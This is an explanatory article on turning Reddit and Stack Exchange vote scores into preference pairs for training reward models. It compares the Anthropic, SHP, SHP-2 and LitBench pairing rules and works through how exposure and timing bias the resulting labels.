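# Reddit and Stack Exchange votes as preference data for training language models

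## How votes work on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and how reward models use preferences

On Reddit and Stack Exchange, people write posts and answers, and other people vote on them. Developers of language models use those votes as training data. When two answers to the same question have different scores, a developer can treat them as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), the best-known dataset of this kind, holds 385,000 such pairs from 18 sections of Reddit. The voters weren't trying to train a model, so whether their votes suit a developer's purpose depends on how the two sites work and how training uses the pairs.

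### Reddit

Reddit, which opened in 2005, is a collection of discussion boards, called subreddits, each with its own topic and moderators. A user starts a discussion with a post, which may be a question, a link or a picture. Other users can reply to the post and to each other's comments. The Next Web (2026) reported that the site had 130 million daily users and more than 100,000 communities. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reported a total of more than 27 billion posts and comments.

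Each Reddit post and comment has an up arrow and a down arrow. Any logged-in user can vote up or down once on each item, and neither vote lowers the voter's own karma. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, plus 1 for the author's own vote, which Reddit adds automatically. A new comment therefore starts at 1, and a comment with 12 upvotes from other users and 4 downvotes has a score of 9.

A busy post can collect hundreds of comments, so their order on the page largely determines which ones people read. Readers can choose an order, such as newest first or "controversial", which favors comments with many votes in both directions. *What Is Reddit?*, a guide in the journal *Kairos*, lists highest score first as the default. The "best" order, which Reddit introduced in 2009, does not simply put the highest score first, and this matters for anyone who builds data from scores.

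"Best" deals with the problem that a comment with one upvote and no downvotes has 100% approval, but from a single voter. The method treats the votes so far as a sample. It estimates what share of votes would be upvotes if many more people voted, and then ranks the comment by the low end of that estimate, the Wilson lower bound. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, gives the formula:

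lower bound = [ p + z²/2n − z·√( (p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of upvotes so far, n is the number of votes, and z sets how cautious the estimate is (1.96 for a 95% confidence interval). With few votes, the interval is wide and its lower bound is far below p. The lower bound moves closer to p as votes accumulate.

Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes an example that Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind *xkcd*, used to explain the system to Reddit's users. The table shows the calculation for this example, leaving out the extra point for the author's vote.

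| Upvotes | Downvotes | Upvotes minus downvotes | Share of upvotes | Wilson lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 91% | 0.62 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.21 |

Under "best", the comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote goes above the comment with 40 and 20, although its score is less than half as high. A dataset that labels the higher-scoring comment as the preferred one would make the opposite choice. A version of Reddit's code that amix (2016), in *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)*, rewrote and posted has z at about 1.28, which is less cautious but leaves these three comments in the same order. That code is a decade old, and Reddit may have changed the formula since. (Reddit also uses the name "best" for a ranking of posts in a user's home feed. That one relies on machine learning to predict what the individual user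 will like, as Social Media Today reported, and has nothing to do with the Wilson bound.)

Munroe considered it a strength of the system that a promising comment with few votes goes near the top, where it quickly gets more votes that correct any mistake in its ranking. This also creates a feedback loop, because votes determine a comment's position, which affects how many people get the chance to vote on it.

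### Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. The largest is Stack Overflow, which is for programmers. One user asks a question and others post answers. The asker can mark one answer as accepted to show that it solved the problem. Readers vote on both questions and answers, and each post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

On Stack Exchange, users mostly have to earn the right to vote. They do this by gaining points, called reputation, which come mainly from other people's votes. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points. Full voting rights on Stack Overflow start at 15 points for upvotes and 125 for downvotes. Stack Overflow also introduced "free votes" for newcomers (Stack Overflow, 2025). According to its help page, newcomers get at most five a week, and these votes don't add to the post author's reputation. The company made the scheme permanent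 in October 2025, when users were casting roughly 1,000 to 1,200 free upvotes and 100 to 200 free downvotes a day (Stack Overflow, 2025).

Under Stack Overflow's published rules, a user who votes down an answer loses 1 point of reputation, and the author of the answer loses 2. Reddit does not penalize users for voting down. A poor answer on Stack Overflow may therefore stay at 0 or 1 because nobody wanted to lose reputation by voting it down, while a poor comment on Reddit can fall lower without that deterrent. The same gap between two scores need not mean the same thing on both sites.

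Stack Overflow considered Reddit's formula in 2009 but kept its simpler rule of ranking answers by score, highest first. It pointed out that few of its questions get more than 30 answers, that daily voting limits keep its vote counts far below Reddit's, and that downvotes are probably rarer where casting one carries a penalty. Another concern was that readers would be confused to see a lower score ranked above a higher one. A Stack Exchange help page, *Vote up*, describes one exception, which puts the accepted answer at the top regardless of its score unless the asker wrote it. Where that exception applies, the asker alone decides which answer later readers see first.

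### Public scores

Both sites show the score next to each item, so voters can see what earlier voters thought before they decide. For years, anyone who could load a page could also copy its scores. Reddit is now narrowing that access. In August 2026 it announced that the older version of its site would require a login, and in October that the whole site would mostly require one, partly to stop bots from scraping its data. Tests were to begin outside the United States before the end of the year. Fischer reported that visitors who follow a link or a search result will still see the page it leads to.

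### What a reward model does with a pair

A language model can produce many different responses to the same prompt, and developers want it to produce the ones people would prefer. It is hard to write down a rule for which responses are better, so developers train a second model to estimate this. This reward model, also called a preference model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in two stages. Developers first train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert and colleagues prefer to think of the reward model as a target for the second stage rather than as an accurate picture of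 human values. If longer answers or jokes happened to win in the pairs, the language model will tend to write longer answers or more jokes.

Preference pairs contain no rewards, only winners and losers. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their hidden scores:

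P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. The reward model's job is to supply the r values. During training, each pair adds a penalty, or loss, that is small when the model gave a high probability to the outcome in the label:

loss = −ln P(preferred response beats the other one)

Suppose the model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if A is labeled the better response, and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if B is.

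After each pair, training adjusts the model to lower the loss, and the push on the gap between the two rewards is proportional to the probability the model had given to the answer that lost. In the example, that probability is 0.27 if the label favors A and 0.73 if it favors B. So if A is the better answer and B won only because it was higher on the page, the wrong label pushes the model almost three times as hard as the right one would have. With a large dataset, some of this averages out if the errors are random, but not if they all favor the same kind of answer, because the model then learns that bias.

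The formula depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any probability. This suits votes fairly well, because a score of 50 may be very high in a small subreddit but unremarkable in a large one. A researcher who compares only responses to the same post doesn't need to put scores from different subreddits on one scale.

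### Labels made to order, and votes that already exist

Most of the theory and practice of reward models developed around elicited labels, which are judgments from people asked to compare or rate responses. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, a labeler talked with a model and marked which of two possible replies was better, and by how much, on an eight-point scale. Training used only which reply was better and ignored the strength of the preference.

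Such labels are expensive. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that getting the most out of human data takes hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. One of the smaller contracts with a data vendor might cost about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries. The buyer has to write detailed instructions and can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, while buyer and vendor work out what they want. Little of this data becomes public, and as of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all of its human preference data and their collection methods. Many newer teams skip human labels and use judgments from AI models or reward models that others have trained.

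Votes are naturally occurring preferences. People cast them for their own reasons, and researchers infer the preferences afterward. Votes are appealing as training data because millions already exist and nobody has to pay a labeler. One score can also pool the reactions of hundreds of readers, whereas an elicited label often comes from a single worker. The questions come from people who wanted an answer, which may not be true of prompts written for a labeling project.

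The drawback of using votes this way is that nobody directly compared the two responses. A labeler reads two texts and chooses one, while a Reddit voter clicks an arrow on a comment or scrolls on, and may never see the comment that a researcher later pairs with it. Both responses were also written by people. Lambert's textbook recommends collecting preferences on the outputs of the model being trained, or of a close relative, because different models write in different ways. Votes on human comments can't meet that condition, so a reward model trained on them has to apply what it learned from human writing to model outputs.

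### Four assumptions

To read a preference out of two scores, a researcher has to assume four things.

1. Readers had a fair chance of seeing both responses. A labeler sees both because the task consists of reading them. A comment that arrived late, or sits far down the page, may have a low score because few people got that far, and the score alone can't separate that case from dislike. Miller notes that many people who find something mediocre don't rate it at all, and suggests that positive ratings per view may be a better guide than positive ratings per rating. Vote counts on their own don't allow that calculation.

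2. Voters judged independently. A score of 200 is strong evidence if some 200 people made up their own minds. If many of them followed the number already on the screen, which researchers call herding, the later votes add much less information than their count suggests.

3. A vote means "helpful" or "correct". Neither site can hold voters to one meaning. Someone may upvote a comment because it is funny, or because they agree with it. Stack Overflow itself describes votes only as a sign of what "the community values". The accepted answer looks firmer, but it records one asker's verdict. Since February 2026, when Stack Overflow (2026) opened an experiment with opinion-based questions to all users, the site has also hosted questions that have no single right answer to begin with.

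4. The voters resemble the people the model will serve. Votes on Reddit come from users who log in and bother to click, and votes on Stack Overflow come largely from users who have earned reputation there. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, complained in late 2025 that r/popular, a feed of posts from across the site, mainly showed what its most active users liked, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025). A language model for the general public will also serve many people who have never voted on either site.

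## Rules for turning vote counts into preference pairs

A copy of a Reddit thread or a Stack Exchange question contains the text of each response, its score and the time it appeared. To turn this into preference pairs, a developer has to decide which responses to compare, how to rank them and which comparisons to leave out. Developers have made these decisions differently, so two responses that form a pair under one rule may not under another.

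### Anthropic's vote pairs

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, set out one of the earliest rules. They worked at Anthropic and wanted a large supply of data to train a preference model on before they moved to a smaller set of elicited labels. Their procedure for Stack Exchange was:

1. Take the votes on each answer to a question. (The number can be negative, so it must be upvotes minus downvotes, although the paper calls it "upvotes".)
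2. If the number is negative, give the answer −1.
3. Otherwise, calculate log2(1 + upvotes) and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Add 1 if the asker accepted the answer.
5. Pick two answers with different results and label the higher one as better. If all the answers have the same result, skip the question.

Call the result the answer's level, to avoid confusing it with the score on the page. The levels come out as follows.

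| Score on the page | Level, before the point for acceptance |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 |
| 22 to 44 | 5 |
| 45 to 89 | 6 |

Taking the logarithm keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes which of two answers wins. Rounding the result determines which answers can be paired. Answers with scores of 22 and 44 round to the same level and can't form a pair, even though one score is twice the other. Answers with scores of 44 and 45 can, because they round to different levels.

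Acceptance adds one level, roughly the same as doubling the score, so the asker's choice can outweigh other users' votes. An accepted answer with a score of 200 reaches level 9 and ranks above an unaccepted answer with a score of 350, which reaches level 8.

Askell and colleagues used a simpler rule for Reddit. They paired two chains of comments below the same post that differed only in the last comment, and labeled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. The two replies being compared can therefore be deep in a conversation, with everything above them as the prompt. The team removed deleted comments and comments from bots, and used only about 50 subreddits that they believed had the best data. Some of these, such as r/askscience, exist for questions, but the list also includes r/Showerthoughts and r/mildlyinteresting, where a comment can be good without being helpful.

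The result was 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. Neither rule uses the time a response was posted, so an answer that scored higher because it was posted a year earlier still counts as the better answer.

### The Hugging Face version

Anthropic did not publish its pairs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released a dataset, stack-exchange-preferences, that adapts Anthropic's Stack Exchange rule. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it at 10.8 million examples, with each answer scored by its upvotes and whether it was accepted.

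The set groups the answers to each question but leaves the pairing to the user, whose method determines the number of pairs. A question with six answers, all at different levels, gives one pair under Anthropic's procedure but 15 if a researcher uses every possible pair. *StackExchange Paired*, a public dataset built from the Hugging Face set, includes at most ten pairs per question and still has more than 10 million rows. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses all pairs of answers with different scores, but leaves out the sites and posts that consist mostly of code. Hugging Face's tutorial *Using LLaMA models with TRL* uses far less data, training a reward model on 100,000 pairs and testing it on another 50,000.

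### Stanford Human Preferences

In SHP, Stanford treats one comment as preferred to another on the same post only if it has the higher score and was posted later. The earlier comment usually had more time to collect votes, so greater exposure is a less likely explanation when the later one scores higher. If the earlier comment has the higher score, SHP leaves the pair out, because exposure alone might explain the result.

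Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky, who made the dataset, first chose 18 subreddits. Each had at least 100,000 subscribers, and its posts normally asked a question or gave an instruction. They also wanted subreddits where users valued responses for being helpful and where responses had some objective basis beyond personal experience. r/askscience met that standard but r/AskAmericans did not.

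Reddit makes it hard to get past the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, so the SHP team took each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search function to look for the 25 posts most similar to each. This gave up to 7,500 different posts per subreddit. SHP therefore consists of very popular questions and questions that resemble them, rather than a random sample of what people ask on Reddit.

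The posts and comments also had to pass these filters:

| Requirement | What it throws away |
| --- | --- |
| The post has its own text and isn't just a link | Discussions of an outside page that a model would not see |
| The post dates from before 2023 | All newer questions |
| Nobody edited the post | Questions that may have changed after people answered them |
| The post is not marked as adult content | Adult questions, including any serious ones |
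| The post's author is not a moderator or a deleted user | Announcements, and questions from people who have left |
| The post has a score of at least 10 | Questions that attracted little approval |
| Both comments reply directly to the post | Replies to other comments, which Anthropic's rule includes |
| Neither comment comes from the asker, a moderator or a deleted user | Thank-you notes, clarifications and removal notices, along with any real answers by these people |
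| Each comment has a score of at least 2 | Comments that nobody voted for, and all those that voters disliked on balance |
| The team collected at most 50 comments per post | The rest of very long threads |

Excluding moderators matters because raw Reddit data contains a lot of their text. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a dataset of stories from r/WritingPrompts, where users write fiction in response to a prompt. A story counts as well liked if its score is at least 10. Many of the low-scoring "stories" were notices that a moderator had removed a submission. The researchers deleted 1,957 entries with the standard removal phrase, all from the low-scoring group. A model trained on the uncleaned data could have learned to recognize moderators' boilerplate and appeared to have learned something about fiction.

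The same researchers found a second clue to a story's score, which they didn't remove. Signs that the author had edited the text appeared in 1,439 high-scoring stories and 866 low-scoring ones, because authors more often return to popular stories. SHP's filter covers edits to posts but not to comments, so its comments may still include notes their authors added after the votes came in.

Comments in SHP must have a score of at least 2. That score includes the commenter's automatic vote, so even the losing comment in a pair had a net gain of at least one vote from other users. A reward model can therefore learn from SHP to tell a good answer from a slightly better one, but it can learn almost nothing about answers that a community rejected. Stanford chose these pairs to reflect helpfulness and warns against using SHP to reduce harmful output.

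These rules leave SHP with 385,563 pairs, spread unevenly across subreddits. r/AskEngineers has the most, with 62,888. Two subreddits about cooking and baking together have 98,014, a quarter of the total, while r/AskSocialScience has 3,041. Developers who train on the whole dataset without rebalancing it will give cooking and baking questions about 32 times the weight of social science.

### ELI5, which has scores but no pairs

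Researchers had used Reddit scores before without treating them as preferences. To train models to write long answers, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, collected 272,000 questions from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for explanations in very simple language. They kept a question if it and at least one of its answers had scores of 2 or more, and used the highest-scoring answer as the reference that a model should try to match.

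Fan and colleagues used scores as a quality check because they wanted evidence that at least one person besides the author had read the thread and found it suitable. They reported that 63% of the questions had at least one other answer that met the same threshold, and they regarded these as further valid answers rather than as the losing side of a preference pair.

Stanford argues that comments and scores aren't enough to infer a preference, which counts against the easy method of labeling the higher-scoring of two such answers as better. Applying SHP's rule requires knowing when each comment appeared.

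### How one comment ends up in many pairs

Suppose four comments appear under a post in the order A, B, C, D and finish with scores of 30, 12, 45 and 20. They form six possible pairs. In three of them, the later comment has the higher score, so SHP would include C over A, C over B, and D over B. In the other three, the earlier comment has the higher score, so SHP would leave them out.

So C wins twice and B loses twice, while A, with the second-highest score in the thread, appears only as a loser. If A had finished with 50, it wouldn't appear at all, because no later comment would have beaten it and its own wins wouldn't count, since it was posted first. The timing rule regularly removes early, top-scoring comments like this, and some of them must be the best answers in their threads.

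A post with 50 comments could produce up to 1,225 pairs, with each comment in 49 of them, but only if every comment outscored all the earlier ones, so real numbers are much lower. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* reports that the r/explainlikeimfive part of SHP, after some cleaning, has 18,013 training pairs made from 17,096 responses to 3,786 questions. Each response appears in about two pairs on average.

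Because the same comment can appear in many pairs, SHP contains much less independent evidence than 385,000 separate judgments would. If a comment scores unusually high because of a joke in its first line, the joke affects every pair that comment wins. A model can also memorize a comment it sees many times. For this reason, Stanford recommends making few passes through the data and suggests limiting the number of pairs from any one post. It also split the data by post, so that no thread appears in both the training and test sets.

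### The score ratio

For each pair, SHP gives a score ratio, the preferred comment's score divided by the other comment's score. Stanford treats a high ratio as a sign of a strong preference. In one test, it trained a model on r/AskCulinary using only pairs with a ratio of at least 2 and no more than five pairs per post. This model was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 than one trained on more data, and Stanford saw no real downside.

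*UltraFeedback* (2023) followed this advice. It applied both limits to SHP before mixing it with other data to train a reward model, and used 198,556 pairs. *VPO* (2024) also limited each post to five pairs, but used the two scores to calculate a target probability that one comment is better. A narrow win therefore counts as weaker evidence than a wide one, whereas both would usually get the same label.

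*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) uses 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. Each post had to have at least one pair of answers in which one had 30% more upvotes than the other. The researchers set each pair's margin, which is how far apart training tries to push the two rewards, to log10 of the ratio between the votes. The margin is 1 when one answer has ten times the votes of the other, and about 0.3 when it has twice the votes.

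A ratio is less reliable when scores are small. Scores of 4 and 2 give the same ratio as 400 and 200, although a couple of voters could have reversed the first result. Reddit's automatic vote also distorts small scores. Without it, the scores of 4 and 2 would be 3 and 1, raising the ratio from 2 to 3.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded that the size of the gap between the two scores in a pair made no significant difference to performance. They grouped Stack Exchange pairs by this gap, trained a model on each group, and tested the models on five sets of benchmarks for reward models. On RewardBench, the model trained on gaps of 1 or 2 was 79.9% accurate, compared with 84% to 86% for models trained on larger gaps. But on RM-Bench, the model trained on the smallest gaps did best, at 75.2%, and the one trained on gaps of 11 or more did worst, at 71.1%.

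Wang and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily contradict Stanford's. Stanford tested its model on other votes from the same subreddit, while Wang and colleagues tested theirs on data unrelated to Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues also measured the gap between vote counts as a difference instead of a ratio. Filtering by ratio may help a model predict votes without making it a better judge of other responses.

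### SHP-2

Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* appeared on Hugging Face in July 2023 and applies the timing rule on a much larger scale. It has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites.

The Reddit filters stayed the same, but the Stack Exchange filters are looser. A question needs a score of 5 instead of 10, and it can have been edited if the edit came before the answers. There is no limit of 50 responses per post, since Stack Exchange questions have fewer responses. An answer only needs a nonzero score.

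That last condition lets in answers with negative scores. SHP-2's rationale is that Stack Exchange has stricter moderation than Reddit, so a negative score there probably means that an answer is wrong or misinformed rather than abusive. Pairs with such answers could teach a reward model what a poor answer looks like, which the original SHP can hardly do. The condition is still a little odd, because an answer with one net downvote can appear in a pair, but an answer with no votes, or with three upvotes and three downvotes, can't.

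The score ratio also doesn't work with negative scores. The dataset defines it so that it is always at least 1, but dividing the preferred answer's score by the other's gives −5 for scores of 5 and −1, and 0.25 for scores of −1 and −4. A developer who keeps only ratios of 2 or more would lose every pair with a negative score, including those in which voters approved of one answer and rejected the other, which ought to be among the clearest preferences in the data. Using the difference between the scores, or Anthropic's levels, would avoid the problem.

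### Two pairs from the datasets

Stanford illustrates SHP and SHP-2 with a pair from r/AskCulinary, and SHP-2 with a second one from the Stack Exchange site for academics.

In the first example, someone wants to separate about ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds and is tired of using tweezers. One comment suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue, and explains how cooks use it on citrus fruit. The other says that raspberry stains on a dress will fade over time. The Pectinex comment has the higher score and is the only one that offers a way to separate the seeds.

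In the second, a researcher asks what to say if a paper's author asks whether the researcher was its anonymous reviewer. The first answer says it is fine to tell the truth and gives the example of a reviewer who let the authors name them in a later paper. The second answer recounts how the physicist Howard Percy Robertson reviewed a paper by Einstein and Rosen and apparently never told Einstein he had done so.

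| | Raspberries | Anonymous review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the preferred response | 340 | 5 |
| Score of the other response | 166 | 2 |
| Difference between the scores | 174 | 3 |
| Score ratio | 2.05 | 2.5 |
| How much later the preferred response appeared | 2 seconds | 23,048 seconds (about 6 hours 24 minutes) |

The academic pair has the stronger preference by score ratio, although its two answers differ by only three votes. Both pairs would pass a filter that requires a ratio of at least 2, but one more vote for the losing answer in the academic pair would lower its ratio to 1.67 and exclude it. One more vote for the stain comment would hardly change the ratio in its pair.

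The raspberry pair also shows that the timing rule has a sharp cutoff. The Pectinex comment appeared two seconds after the other one, so both had practically the same amount of time to collect votes. If it had appeared two seconds before, the evidence would be just as good, but SHP would not contain the pair. A rule that compares comments posted at about the same time, like the one used for the DialogRPT ranking models, would accept the pair in either order.

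Anthropic's rule gives the same winner for the academic pair unless the asker accepted the first answer. The first answer's score of 2 gives log2(3) ≈ 1.58, which rounds to 2, and the Robertson answer's score of 5 gives log2(6) ≈ 2.58, which rounds to 3, so the Robertson answer wins by one level. Acceptance would raise the first answer to level 3 as well, and there would be no pair. SHP-2 doesn't record which answer the asker accepted, so its users can't check.

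Wang and colleagues count acceptance as one extra upvote instead of a whole level. Under their rule the scores would be 3 and 5, and the Robertson answer would win even if the asker had accepted the other one.

Stanford's description of each dataset contradicts itself about which comment came first. The list of selection criteria says the preferred comment came "no later than" the other one. Taken literally, this would keep only the pairs that exposure could explain. The introduction says the preferred comment came after the other. The field for the time difference also counts the seconds from the less preferred comment to the more preferred one, and is never negative. Both examples fit the introduction, so "no later than" is almost certainly a slip for "no earlier than". Later users have read it that way too. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*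 (2026) describes the preferred comment as the later one with the higher score. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from the selection list alone would get the wrong pairs.

### Variations on the timing rule

In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used Stanford's timing rule to build ComPRed, a dataset for studying how preferences differ between communities. It covers 187 subreddits on topics such as politics, gender and finance. They made Stanford's optional advice compulsory, requiring a score ratio of at least 2 and allowing at most five pairs per thread. They also removed comments that had changed since posting, which deals with telltale edits, and dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other.

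*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of paired stories from r/WritingPrompts. Both stories in a pair needed at least 10 upvotes, their vote counts had to differ by at least 25%, and the story with more upvotes had to be the one posted later. The longer story won in 65% of these pairs, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

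They then checked whether these restrictions were worth the loss of data by training the same small model on looser versions of the dataset. Without the timing rule, there were 395,000 pairs, but accuracy on the test set leveled off at about 65%. With the timing rule but no correction for length, there were 1.03 million pairs and accuracy reached about 70%, but the model strongly favored longer stories. The full set of restrictions did better than either version, with a small fraction of the data.

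The test pairs had passed the same filters as the training pairs, so the comparison favors a model trained on pairs filtered that way. The experiment still shows that the choice of rule can matter more than having ten or twenty times as many pairs, but it can't show that readers who saw both stories would agree with the labels.

Other developers have prioritized dataset size. *PrefPalette* (2025) takes 10,000 pairs from each of 680 subreddits, about 6.8 million pairs, and labels the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. Wang and colleagues used every Stack Exchange post they could get and accepted any difference in score between two replies, with no condition on when they were posted. Even so, many posts were unusable because most had only one reply and many replies had no upvotes. The final dataset had about 15 million pairs.

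The table compares Anthropic's unpublished pairs with the datasets that other researchers have released.

| Dataset | Size | Source | Rule | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELI5, from Fan and colleagues | 272,000 questions | r/explainlikeimfive | Highest-scoring answer is the reference; no pairs | Yes, released in 2019 |
| Stack Exchange pairs, from Askell and colleagues | 5.8 million training pairs | Stack Exchange | Higher level, based on votes and acceptance | No |
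| Reddit pairs, from Askell and colleagues | 1.1 million training pairs | About 50 subreddits | More upvotes on the last comment | No |
| stack-exchange-preferences | 10.8 million examples | Stack Exchange | Scores based on votes and acceptance; users make the pairs | Yes |
| *StackExchange Paired* | More than 10 million pairs | stack-exchange-preferences | Higher score; at most 10 pairs per question | Yes |
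| SHP, from Stanford | 385,563 pairs | 18 subreddits | Later comment has the higher score | Yes |
| *SHP-2* | 4.8 million pairs | 70 subreddits, 59 Stack Exchange sites | Same as SHP, with looser filters for Stack Exchange | Yes |
| ComPRed, from Kumar and colleagues | 1.37 million training pairs | 187 subreddits | Same as SHP, with a ratio of at least 2 and at most 5 pairs per thread | Yes |
| LitBench, from Fein and colleagues | 43,827 training and 2,480 test pairs | r/WritingPrompts | Later story wins by at least 25%; balanced for length | Yes |

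## When a higher score implies a preference, in theory

A comment's score depends on how many people saw it and how they reacted. A simple model separates the two:

net votes = exposure × net approval rate

A comment's net votes are its upvotes minus its downvotes, excluding the point that Reddit adds for the author. Its exposure is the number of potential voters who saw it. Its net approval rate is the share of those voters who upvoted it minus the share who downvoted it. If 1,000 potential voters see a comment and 40 upvote it while 10 downvote it, it has 30 net votes and a net approval rate of 3%.

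*Social Information Processing in Social News Aggregation* used a similar model for Digg, a site where people voted on news stories. In the model, each story had a visibility and an "interestingness", the chance that someone who saw it would vote for it. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) applied the idea to Reddit posts. It defined a post's quality as the score it would get if every post were shown to the same number of users, with no visible scores to sway them.

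To tell which of two comments is better, a developer needs their approval rates, but the data contains only vote counts, and each count is the approval rate multiplied by the number of viewers. Stoddard points out that an item with 5 votes may have had 5 viewers or 500.

### Exposure and the timing rule

Suppose an early comment gets 1,000 views at a net approval rate of 3%, for 30 net votes. The table compares it with three possible later comments. In each comparison, the better comment is the one with the higher net approval rate.

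| Views of the later comment | Net approval rate | Net votes | Better comment | Label if the higher score always wins | Under SHP's timing rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 5% | 20 | Later | Early (wrong) | Dropped |
| 700 | 5% | 35 | Later | Later (right) | Kept, right |
| 2,000 | 2% | 40 | Early | Later (wrong) | Kept, wrong |

The timing rule prevents the error with 400 views, but only by discarding the pair. The error with 2,000 views remains because the rule depends on when a comment appeared, not how many people saw it.

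The rule is valid if the later comment had no more exposure than the earlier one. More net votes from an audience of the same size or smaller can only come from a higher approval rate. This condition is stricter than it needs to be. The label is still right as long as

later exposure / earlier exposure < later net votes / earlier net votes

The comment with 35 net votes could have had up to 1,166 views and still had a higher approval rate than the early comment. The comment with 40 has a third more votes than the early comment but twice the views, so its approval rate is lower and the label that prefers it is wrong.

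If readers arrived at a steady pace and looked at everything on the page, the later comment would always have less exposure. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) simulated voters who arrived evenly and voted at random among the comments already posted. Earlier comments got more votes, though the advantage was smaller than in real threads. But readers don't look at everything. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that posts near the top of a Reddit page get far more attention than those below. If the "best" order moves a later comment to the top just before a thread becomes popular, most of the thread's readers may see that comment and never reach the earlier ones. A researcher can't tell from the two timestamps whether this happened.

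The argument for the timing rule also requires the winning comment to have positive net votes. SHP's minimum score of 2 ensures this, but SHP-2 includes Stack Exchange answers with negative scores. Suppose an early answer has a score of −4 from 100 views and a later one has −1 from 10 views. The later answer passes the rule because it has a higher score and less exposure, but its net approval rate is −10%, compared with −4% for the early answer. When both scores are negative, extra exposure lowers a score, so a later answer can pass the rule just because fewer people had the chance to vote it down.

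If one answer scores above zero and the other below, exposure can't explain the difference, because it doesn't change the sign of a score. The label would then be right whichever answer came first, but the timing rule still drops the pair if the earlier answer scored higher.

### What the timing rule selects for

A later comment can outscore an earlier one because it is better or because it had unusual exposure. Keeping only the later comments that outscored earlier ones therefore raises the share that had unusual exposure.

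To see how much this can matter, suppose 400 later comments each appear in a thread with the same early comment as before (1,000 views, 30 net votes). Of these, 180 get 400 views, 180 get 700, and 40 get 2,000. Within each group, half have an approval rate of 2% and half have 5%.

| Views | Approval rate | Number of comments | Net votes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 2% | 90 | 8 | Early comment wins, rightly |
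| 400 | 5% | 90 | 20 | Early comment wins, wrongly |
| 700 | 2% | 90 | 14 | Early comment wins, rightly |
| 700 | 5% | 90 | 35 | Later comment wins, rightly |
| 2,000 | 2% | 20 | 40 | Later comment wins, wrongly |
| 2,000 | 5% | 20 | 100 | Later comment wins, rightly |

Without a timing rule, 110 of the 400 labels (27.5%) are wrong. The timing rule keeps 130 pairs, of which 20 (about 15%) are wrong. This is a clear improvement here, but comments with 2,000 views make up 31% of the winners, compared with 10% of the later comments, and they account for all the remaining errors. With other numbers, the rule could increase the error rate. If the comments with 400 views had 700 instead, the error rate would be 5% without the rule and 9% with it.

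Another problem is that the later comment is the preferred one in every pair. Search engine researchers had a similar problem when they trained ranking models on clicks. If someone skips the first result and clicks the third, it is reasonable to infer that they preferred the third. But Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) note in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that this method only produces preferences that go against the order on the page. Models trained on these preferences tend to learn to reverse that order.

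A reward model trained on SHP isn't given timestamps, so it can't learn directly that later comments win, but it can learn to favor wording that is more common in them. Suppose the phrase "as others have said" appears in 20% of later comments and 5% of earlier ones, and has no effect on votes. In pairs where only one comment contains the phrase, that comment will be the later one, and so the winner, about 83% of the time (0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 against 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04). The model would therefore learn to reward the phrase.

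### A score is not a head-to-head vote

Even with equal exposure, a higher score does not necessarily mean that most readers prefer the comment. For example, 100 people might read comments A and B. Sixty like both but prefer B, so they upvote both. The other forty like only A, so they upvote only A. A gets 100 votes and B gets 60, although 60% of the readers prefer B.

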